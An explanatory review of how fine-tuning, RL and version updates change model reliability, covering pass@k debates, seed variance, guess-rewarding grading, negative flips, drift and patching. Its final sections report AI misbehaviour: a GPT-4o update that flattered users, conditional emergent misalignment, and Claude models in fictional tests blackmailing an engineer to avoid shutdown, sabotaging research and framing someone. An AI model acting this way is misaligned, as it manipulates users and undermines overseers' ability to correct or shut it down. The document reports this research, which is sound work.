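Researchers agree that RLVR raises average performance but disagree about whether it lets a model do anything new. Yue and colleagues say it doesn't, at least with current methods. They found that the starting models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can add new ways of reasoning. Zhou also holds that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing answers more or less frequent.

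Wang and colleagues argue the opposite. They built tests from four artificial systems of algebra, including ones based on knitting instructions and the turns of a Rubik's cube, so that the problems could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations in a row. After training, 22.6% of the tasks on which a starting model had failed all 128 attempts reached a success rate of at least one in eight. The average success rate on these tasks was 60%.

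They explain this by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Training on individual steps can therefore make an apparently impossible task feasible, even if the model never practises the whole task.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. At a success rate of 0.24%, it would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, in which case Wang and colleagues would class the task as beyond it. With 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues considered realistic, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time, in which case they would say it already had the ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts to allow. Either way, the user gets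 a model that often completes a task it almost never completed before.

Yuan and colleagues also believe that RLVR adds abilities, and that losses elsewhere hide them in the overall pass@256. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Some of these changes will be noise, because if training had no effect on a problem that was solved once in 512 attempts, the success would be as likely to fall in the 256 attempts after training as in the 256 before. They calculate that it takes at least five successes after training to make chance an unlikely explanation.

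A second experiment used only training problems without a single success in the current group of eight, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on hard tests. This doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. A problem with a *p* = 0.05 chance of success on each attempt is nearly certain to be solved within 256 attempts, yet it produces no success in 66% of groups of eight. Many of the problems in this experiment were probably like this.

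Fine-tuning can make single responses less reliable on some questions. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, even though the training data consisted entirely of single operations. Qwen models mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues call the loss "capability erosion" and attribute it to the training objective, under which larger gains on many questions outweigh losses on a few.

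### Where the gains stop

Rath and colleagues tested how far the benefits extend by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small instruction-tuned model, on 1,500 school mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions, using three seeds for each.

GRPO raised the average by about five points on new school problems and by about three on the easier problems of MATH-500, which the model had not trained on. It did not improve results on the hardest 100 problems, of which the starting model solved a little over 20% on the first attempt. The average there fell by 0.7 points and pass@16 fell by 3.7, but neither difference was statistically significant.

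The supervised version's average on new school problems fell by one or two points, and on the hard problems it scored about three points below the starting model with one, two or four attempts. Its answers also became more varied, while GRPO's became less varied. Training on correct solutions evidently doesn't guarantee a higher *p*, even when the model wrote them itself, possibly because the researchers kept only the shortest correct solution, which may have taught the model to skip steps it needed.

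*What pass@k Cannot Measure* also explains why consistency must be measured separately. Pass@k and pass^k depend only on *p*, so they are the same for two models with the same *p*, even if one always makes the same mistake and the other makes a different mistake each time. GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3, mostly because the model gave fewer wrong answers. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, GRPO's were only 2–3% less varied than those of the supervised versions.

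Findings on variety are mixed. Rath and colleagues cite another team that found GRPO made word choice more random in two larger models, and suggest that model size, starting point and difficulty may all affect the result. Nearly all of these studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with a single checkable answer, so they provide little evidence about how today's largest models change when developers train them on many kinds of work at once.

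### The same training with a different seed

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If a developer repeats the run with a different seed, they get a different model, and *p* on any question may differ.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this with unsafe requests, which a model ought to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every version 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge whether that version complied. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the version fulfilled.

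Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, although the training data was harmless. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. The second model fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests, and the developer could not have predicted from the data or settings which of the two models to expect.

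The seed explains only part of the nine-point range. The researchers sampled these answers at temperature 0.7, so the scores also vary from one attempt to the next. Even if the models behaved like Loose, that variation alone would typically spread five scores over less than five points. But the nine-point range was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and the widest of 20 is usually partly due to chance. The scores still differed between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no variation.

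Harmfulness rose far less when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with ones Llama had written itself, so some of the increase came from training on unfamiliar answers. They also found that repeated tests of one fine-tuned model generally gave more widely spread scores than repeated tests of the original. Besides making the models less safe on average, fine-tuning seems to have made them less predictable from one test to the next.

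Average scores can be fairly stable across seeds. Zhou's three GRPO runs averaged 24.3%, 25.1% and 26.0% on Omni-MATH. But similar averages don't imply that the models succeed on the same problems, and users get only the model that the developer releases. If that model's *p* is 0.2 on a question where other seeds would have given 0.9, asking again won't help much, and taking a majority vote would make a correct answer less likely.

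### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also decline to answer a question, and most benchmarks score that as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason why models keep making confident false statements. Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns from ordinary text and can't distinguish facts from plausible falsehoods. They persist because developers optimise models to do well on tests, and on most tests guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

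OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the research, illustrates this with birthdays. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Such guesses make answers both false and inconsistent. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, gave three different dates, all wrong.

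The article compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini had an average score two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave a wrong answer almost three times as often. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. A user who got an answer would therefore have had good reason to prefer one from gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite its lower score.

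If the two models know roughly the same facts, GPT-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. Its accuracy was 22%, whereas o4-mini's would have dropped to about 12% if it had answered only a random 48% of the questions. However, the models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't prove that grading caused the difference.

OpenAI's proposed solution is to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points, a right one earns 1 and declining earns 0. Answering has a positive expected score only if p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means

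p > λ / (1 + λ)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is above 90%. On SimpleQA, a penalty of 0.05 points would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini.

RLVR creates the same incentive if the checking program gives zero for anything except the correct answer. Suppose a model declines to answer in seven of eight attempts and makes a lucky guess in the other. GRPO assigns the guess an A of 2.65 and each refusal −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to guess. If all eight attempts are refusals or wrong guesses, they all score zero, so GRPO doesn't make the model more likely to refuse. The average reward rises slightly, but users get more wrong answers.

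OpenAI also disputes that better accuracy will eventually remove such errors. Accuracy on real questions can't reach 100% because some have no answer that a model could work out. A model could still avoid false answers by declining those questions, but only if it can recognise them. The agents in the Princeton study were often poor at recognising their own failures.

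## Whether an updated model keeps the answers that were right

An update can raise the average score and still cause negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong. The opposite change, from wrong to right, is a positive flip. As shares of the whole benchmark,

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 83% after an update, it may have corrected three answers per 100 questions and made no new errors, or corrected 11 and made eight new errors. It could have made up to 17 new errors, because it answers 17 questions incorrectly after the update.

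### Two definitions of the negative flip rate

Researchers use two definitions of the negative flip rate. In the example with eight losses, the rate is 8% as a share of all 100 questions, but 10% as a share of the 80 that the old version got right. The equation above uses the first definition. For an existing user, the second is the chance that a previously right answer is now wrong. The two rates differ most when the old version got few questions right. If it got 20 right and the update lost eight of them, the rate is 8% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

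Sijie Yan and colleagues introduced the first definition for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues applied it to language models and extended it to free text, such as summaries, by counting the outputs that became less similar to a reference. They also proposed counting questions to which the old and new models give different wrong answers, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

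### How many correct answers real updates lose

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Each version answered every question once at temperature 0, with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. The last column uses the second definition.

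| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

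Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but on every benchmark, every updated model got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. One GSM8K problem is to calculate the weekly income of a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total from counting the weekday classes once instead of five times.

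The change in accuracy was a poor predictor of how many correct answers an update lost. On MMLU-Pro, updates lost between 25% and 29% of the old correct answers, although their effects on accuracy ranged from a slight drop to a 14-point gain. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 lost 365 of 1,245 correct answers and gained about 428 others, raising accuracy by 2.1 points. On GSM8K, Gemma gained 35.6 points and lost 4.9% of its correct answers, while Mistral gained 12.7 points and lost 23.6%.

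Lucky guesses probably explain part of the high rates on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Both are multiple-choice tests, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the old version guessed correctly, there's little reason to expect the new one to make the same guess.

The highest loss rate was 55.2%, for Mistral on MATH. The new version was marked wrong on 248 of the 449 problems the old version had answered correctly, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Some of those losses may be marking errors, because the marking program looks for a boxed final answer and otherwise takes the last number in the text. A correct answer in a different format could therefore be marked wrong.

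### Rerunning the unchanged model

Some answers would have changed even without an update. When the old version is rerun, the expected share of negative flips (right answers that become wrong) equals the variance within questions, E[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the old version's probability of answering a given question correctly. A study of updates therefore needs a control in which the old version answers the same questions again.

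Sheng and Lu treat answers at temperature 0 as reproducible and don't report rerunning the same model as a control. Faghih and colleagues report this control for GSM8K, rerunning Gemma-3 4B, GPT-4.1-Mini, and Qwen3 8B (with and without its reasoning mode) at temperature 0 on 902 questions in 6,596 wordings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, so roughly 0.6–1.2% went from right to wrong.

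The smallest loss in the table was 31 correct answers, or 2.4% of the benchmark, when Qwen2.5 was updated to Qwen3 and tested on GSM8K. If the two studies had similar noise, nearly half of those losses could be due to chance, though Sheng and Lu ran the models on their own hardware, which may have made the answers more repeatable. That much noise couldn't explain Mistral's loss of 132 correct answers on the same benchmark.

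Subtracting the flips in the control from the flips after an update seems like an obvious correction, but it can hide real losses. Write *p*′ for the new version's success probability. The expected share of negative flips after the update is E[*p*(1 − *p*′)], and subtracting the control leaves

E[*p*(1 − *p*′)] − E[*p*(1 − *p*)] = E[*p*(*p* − *p*′)]

Questions that got easier for the model make this difference smaller and can cancel out those that got harder. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question benchmark, an update raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 on 200 questions and lowered it from 1 to 0.6 on another 100. If the other 700 stay always right or always wrong, rerunning the old version produces 50 negative flips on average, all among the 200. The update also produces 50 on average, with 10 among the 200 and 40 among the 100. The difference is zero, although the model has become much worse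 at 100 questions.

### Ten answers from each version

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers per question from each version at temperature 0.7. He compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. To separate real changes from noise, he adapted the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error:

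index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

He counts a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

These shares include some noise because Cacioli uses the same standard error for every question in a comparison, which is too small for questions with *p* near 0.5, where answers vary most. The published threshold for Llama is a change of 0.167, so a question counts as changed if it gets two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten. A question whose *p* stayed at 0.5 would be counted as changed about half the time. The paper also gives conflicting counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591, and the table's shares match the lower one.

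Cacioli also compared the results with those from shuffled version labels. Qwen's 254 losses were within the range that shuffling produced. But the shuffling appears to have randomised only the direction of each change. If so, it can't show whether the changes were larger than sampling noise.

The size of the changes is better evidence. Qwen's score changed by at least four correct answers out of ten on 472 (84%) of the 560 changed questions. Only 306 questions improved at all, so Qwen must have lost four or more correct answers on at least 166. Sampling noise alone would produce at most about 40 such losses on average. The update therefore made Qwen substantially worse on at least 6% of the benchmark, even though its accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because it had at least 81 losses of this size and noise could explain up to about 55 of them.

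Losses also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen3 did the same in law, although both models improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen3 because of its higher overall score could have gotten worse answers.

For Llama, Cacioli also checked how well comparing a single answer from each version at temperature 0 detects these changes. Of the 329 flips in this comparison, 83 (25%) were not reliable changes by his index, and 42% of the reliable changes did not show up as flips. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 25% as a share of the unchanged questions. Because the index is lenient, noise probably caused more than 25% of the flips, and some of the "missed" changes are probably noise too.

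### Larger models, reasoning and new prompts

Faghih and colleagues studied 119 model changes, each on one benchmark, by asking every question in several wordings before and after the change. They compared each question's accessibility, the chance that the model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording. None of the changes isolates fine-tuning. In 48 cases they moved to a larger model in the same family, in 30 they turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode, in 21 they added an instruction to reason step by step, and in 20 they used software that searches for better prompts.

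The table shows average results on two benchmarks for the first two types of change, including the reliable share, which is the share of questions a model answered correctly in every tested wording.

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliable share | Questions more accessible | Questions less accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | MMLU | 70.1% to 67.1% | 51.6% to 40.6% | 25% | 32% |
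| Reasoning mode | GSM8K | 89.6% to 92.9% | 70.5% to 78.3% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger model | MMLU | 67.2% to 75.3% | 47.0% to 56.1% | 35% | 19% |
| Larger model | GSM8K | 88.0% to 94.6% | 67.7% to 81.0% | 24% | 5% |

On MMLU, the reasoning mode lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on average across six sizes of Qwen3, but accessibility changed on more than half of the questions. The reliable share fell by 10.9 points, while the share of questions that the models got right in at least one wording rose by about three points. Accuracy can also rise while reliability falls, as with Qwen3 8B, which gained 6.2 points of accuracy and lost 4.4 points of reliable share.

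On GSM8K, the reliable share grew by more points than accuracy in all six reasoning-mode comparisons and all ten moves to a larger model. For someone whose customers word the same problem in different ways, the improvement was larger than the gain in accuracy.

But accuracy on GSM8K was already high, so it had less room to improve. Moving to a larger model cut the share of wrong answers by 55% and the share of questions answered incorrectly in at least one wording by 41%. Accuracy therefore improved somewhat more than reliability when measured by the reduction in failures. The pattern was similar for the reasoning mode, with reductions of 32% and 26%.

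Reruns of unchanged models suggest that many of the apparent losses on GSM8K were noise. In those reruns, 2.6–5.8% of questions became less accessible, compared with 5% after a move to a larger model and 7% with the reasoning mode on. These two changes made 20% and 24% of questions more accessible, far above the 3.0–6.3% in the reruns.

Faghih and colleagues don't report a rerun for MMLU, so it is unknown how much of the 32% was noise. But noise probably doesn't explain why the reliable share fell by more than accuracy in all six sizes of Qwen3, because noise should raise that share about as often as it lowers it.

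Losses in accessibility were common across the 119 changes, even when average accuracy improved. In the 83 cases where accuracy rose, these losses cancelled a median of 32% of the gains in accessibility. In the 19 cases where accuracy moved by at most one point, accessibility still changed for a median of 18% of questions, and for 74% in one case. Changing only the prompt can also reduce accuracy and accessibility. On GSM8K, the prompt-search software lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points and made 18% of questions less accessible.

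### Hosted models that change without a new name

People who use a model through a company's servers may not know when it has changed. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) set up a daily test to detect such changes. It has about 100 short tasks, such as identifying a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or finding a route on a transit map. The models get one attempt at each task and can't search the web.

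Between 17 and 31 August 2026, each model's scores rose and fell from day to day with no consistent trend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lower on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release, but ordinary sampling noise could produce the same pattern.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model with a constant 73% chance of success on every task would typically score about 4.4 points above or below its average. If only half of the total variance came from differences between attempts at the same task, the typical deviation would be about 3.1 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, so they could easily swap places by chance. Running the benchmark several times on the same day would show how much variation to expect from an unchanged model. A change from one day to the next would have to exceed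 that variation to count as evidence of drift.

In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and dropped the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since its release, so a hosted model can change while keeping its name. The timing is suggestive, but a single drop on a test this noisy doesn't show that the change made the model worse.

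Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a much larger change. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June. Small daily tests are more useful for catching changes of that size than for catching shifts of one or two points.

### Predicting which answers an update will lose

If a developer could predict which answers an update will get wrong, it could send those requests to a person or back to the old version. Low confidence is one obvious sign. For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For longer answers, they used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

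Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer (the old version was right and the new one is wrong) as riskier than a randomly chosen kept answer (both are right), so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 0.82–0.85 and the old version's scored 0.74–0.84. The old version's confidence scored only 0.44–0.64 on HumanEval, so lost answers aren't simply the ones the old version was unsure about.

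Sheng and Lu then tested whether comparing the two versions adds useful information. For example, they calculated the new answer's probability under both versions, since a large difference means the update changed the model's behaviour on that request. Such comparisons rarely helped on GSM8K, but they helped for three of the five updates on MATH and more often than other signals on the programming tests.

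No signal worked best everywhere. On HumanEval, Gemma's new confidence scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, and one comparison signal raised the score by 0.34, but for Mistral every comparison signal made predictions worse. With only 10 to 17 lost answers per update, these differences could easily change on a larger test.

Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the type of answer matters. They reason that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so confidence in that decision accounts for most of the risk, while a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of a single line.

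Predicting which right answers an update will lose is also harder in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for the new version's confidence dropped to 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out many questions that the old version got wrong, where there was no right answer to lose. Running both versions shows where their answers differ, but a difference can be a gain as well as a loss.

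### Keeping the old answers

The simplest way to use such a signal is to send the riskiest requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three cases. Choosing the same number of requests at random would have caught about 10% of the lost answers.

| Update and benchmark | Losses caught using confidence | Losses caught by comparing versions | Accuracy change when comparing versions |
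|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Sending a request back to the earlier model can recover a lost answer, but it can also undo one of the update's improvements. In the first case, comparing the versions caught more than a quarter of the losses but still lowered accuracy. The clear success with Gemma recovered five answers, for a net gain of about three correct answers. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, and they note that a developer would need separate data to choose and calibrate one.

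The developer also has to keep the old model running. Comparing versions takes more computation because both models have to process each request before the system can choose an answer. Customers of closed models generally can't compute the signals themselves because doing so requires access to the model's internal values.

Echterhoff and colleagues put the extra work into training instead, so only the new model has to run afterwards. Their method is for companies that take a general base model and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each task. When the base model changes, the company has to retrain the adapters anyway. It then copies the new task adapter and trains the copy, called a "compatibility adapter", on the task's training data again.

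For each token in the training answers, the method checks whether the model with the compatibility adapter predicts the correct token. If it does, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new task model, and otherwise towards those of the old model. The aim is to keep the new model's improvements while using the old model's behaviour where the new one fails.

This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, with the largest reported reduction in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. In the earlier example with eight losses per 100 questions, a 40% reduction would leave about five. The rule doesn't check whether the old model predicted the token correctly, so training can also copy the old model's mistakes. The researchers think users can handle familiar mistakes more easily than new ones, but copying mistakes won't help someone who needs a correct answer.

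A company has to repeat this training for every task and every update, and it needs the old model and the task's training data each time. It also has to check accuracy alongside the flip rate, because a method that copied the old model perfectly would produce no negative flips but also no improvements.

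## Whether fixing a reported failure fixes others like it

A patch is a change a developer makes in response to a specific reported failure. It helps other users only if it also fixes the rest of the failure class, which is the set of failures with the same underlying cause.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps. A user asked an agent to accept all pending Venmo payment requests from roommates and coworkers, and the agent accepted only two of the ten that qualified. It had worked from an incomplete set of results, a mistake it had already made in another task. Teaching it to accept the other eight requests would fix the reported failure, but the agent has to learn to check that it has all the results, whatever the app, to prevent others like it.

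Testing a patch requires measuring the success probability *p* on the reported request, on other requests from the same class, and on unrelated requests, where the patch may have lowered it. The reported request is by far the easiest of the three to measure.

### What each kind of patch can reach

A rollback restores the previous version of the model. It removes every failure that the update introduced, including those nobody has reported yet. But it also removes the update's improvements, and it doesn't fix failures that the previous version also had.

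An output filter blocks bad output without changing the model. How many similar failures it blocks depends on whether a program can recognise them. It can block all badly formatted output. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, point to constrained decoding, which sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the required format. A filter for false statements is much harder to write, because the program would need a way to check what is true.

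A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's conversation. Developers can add one within hours, but it only works in products that include it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes an automated system for retraining small models, reports a run in which accuracy dropped to 11% because the system tested a model without its required system prompt.

Added training examples change the model itself, so their effect doesn't depend on an instruction. But they can't fix every failure. In one *Pioneer Agent* experiment, accuracy stopped at 48.6% because the small model lacked the necessary knowledge. Retraining can also make a good model worse, as fine-tuning at first did to Qwen3-8B, which started at 91.7% on ARC, a science test. Like any other update, this kind of patch can cause negative flips.

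Changing a reward affects every response it scores during training. The change can therefore address a whole class of failures without anyone listing each one, but it can also affect behaviour far from what the developer meant to change. Removing a faulty reward stops it from reinforcing a habit, but a model that has already learned the habit needs further training to lose it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

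On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

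Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the user results.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

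A rollback was the safest patch because several changes could have caused the problem, and OpenAI didn't need to know which one had. Users lost the update's intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data. They also got back whatever sycophancy the earlier version had. OpenAI describes that version only as "more balanced", so *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the incident, lists further work on training, system prompts and guardrails.

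OpenAI says the changed system prompt reduced much of the harm, but it gives no measurements for either the prompt or the rollback, so the case provides little evidence about how much of a class of failures an instruction can fix. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. These should detect a similar update, but not a different problem that nobody had thought to measure.

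### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

One such habit appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that users complained the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

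ChatGPT users could choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing different outputs for the same training task. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions rose with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins.

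OpenAI made three changes, which acted on different parts of the problem:

| Change | What it acted on | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality | Where the habit was most common | Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 |
| Added an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's behaviour in one product | No figures |
| Removed the reward and filtered the training data | The source of the habit in later models | No figures |

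The Codex instruction suppressed mentions of goblins but did not remove the habit from the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, so they are more likely to work across products and wordings. However, the article has no results for a model trained after those changes, so it provides no evidence that they did.

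The filtering also shows how hard it is to decide which outputs belong to the same class of failure. Investigators found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often as well, which a filter for the two reported words would have missed. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so removing all of them would have overcorrected.

### Fixes that cover only the reported case

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution* warns that asking a language model for more training examples like one failure easily produces near-duplicates, with the same names, structure and reasoning in slightly different words. Its method stores a description of the failure's cause with the failed attempts that support that description, then generates examples under varied conditions. Some of these examples show when the behaviour should not occur, which also helps to prevent overcorrection.

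Training a model on even a varied set of examples may do little to change its responses to other examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) introduces a training method that places a separate constraint on each example. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and safety data, the constraints changed how well the model fitted its training examples but barely changed its results on test examples.

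A model can also memorise the examples used to fix a failure and still generalise, so testing it only on those examples can give the wrong impression of what it has learned. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model retrained to produce a missing tool-use format mostly recited its training data when tested on prompts from that data. Yet on 166 other items, it passed 27 that a 600-million-parameter model failed, and failed nine that the smaller model passed. It was also better at copying unfamiliar names from the prompt.

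Some experiments suggest that a model can fail on different wordings of a problem because of the same internal cause. *RESCUE* (2026) located the components behind several recurring reasoning errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one wording of each problem. It then switched off those components while the models answered 100 rephrased examples per error. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error, by an average of 15.0 points for Qwen and 46.2 for Llama.

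This is good evidence that a fix can still work when the original example is reworded. But the rephrased examples kept the same reasoning structure, so they cover only some of the failures a class may contain. Switching off components also differs from fine-tuning, which can change the whole model.

*Where RL Breaks* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary patch. It looked for short phrases common in failed attempts during reinforcement learning. For OLMo2-1B, a very small model, these included "let's recheck" and other phrases announcing a correction. About 7% of its later attempts at school mathematics problems contained one of the phrases. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest.

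The researchers trained the model further on existing text that contained these phrases. The model then used them more often and succeeded more often after using them, which suggests that it could previously announce a correction but not make one. However, raising the success rate of that 7% of attempts to 44% would add only 1.4 points to the average, and the actual gain might be smaller because the phrases may have appeared mainly on harder problems.

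A patch can also work everywhere except near the original failure. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies:

- mixing harmless examples into the bad training data
- training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless responses
- inoculation prompting, where the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general

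The remedies lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour. But with each one, models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data or, after inoculation, the inoculation prompt. A developer who tested only with generic prompts would have concluded that the failure was gone.

### Training on the test

In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared narrow and broad fixes for this failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

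| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of that dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations closely resembling the test, had only a modest effect. Examples that also explained the reasons worked much better. The advice dataset was about as effective as the largest set of dilemmas, even though it contained less than 1/28 as much text and the AI itself never faced the dilemma.

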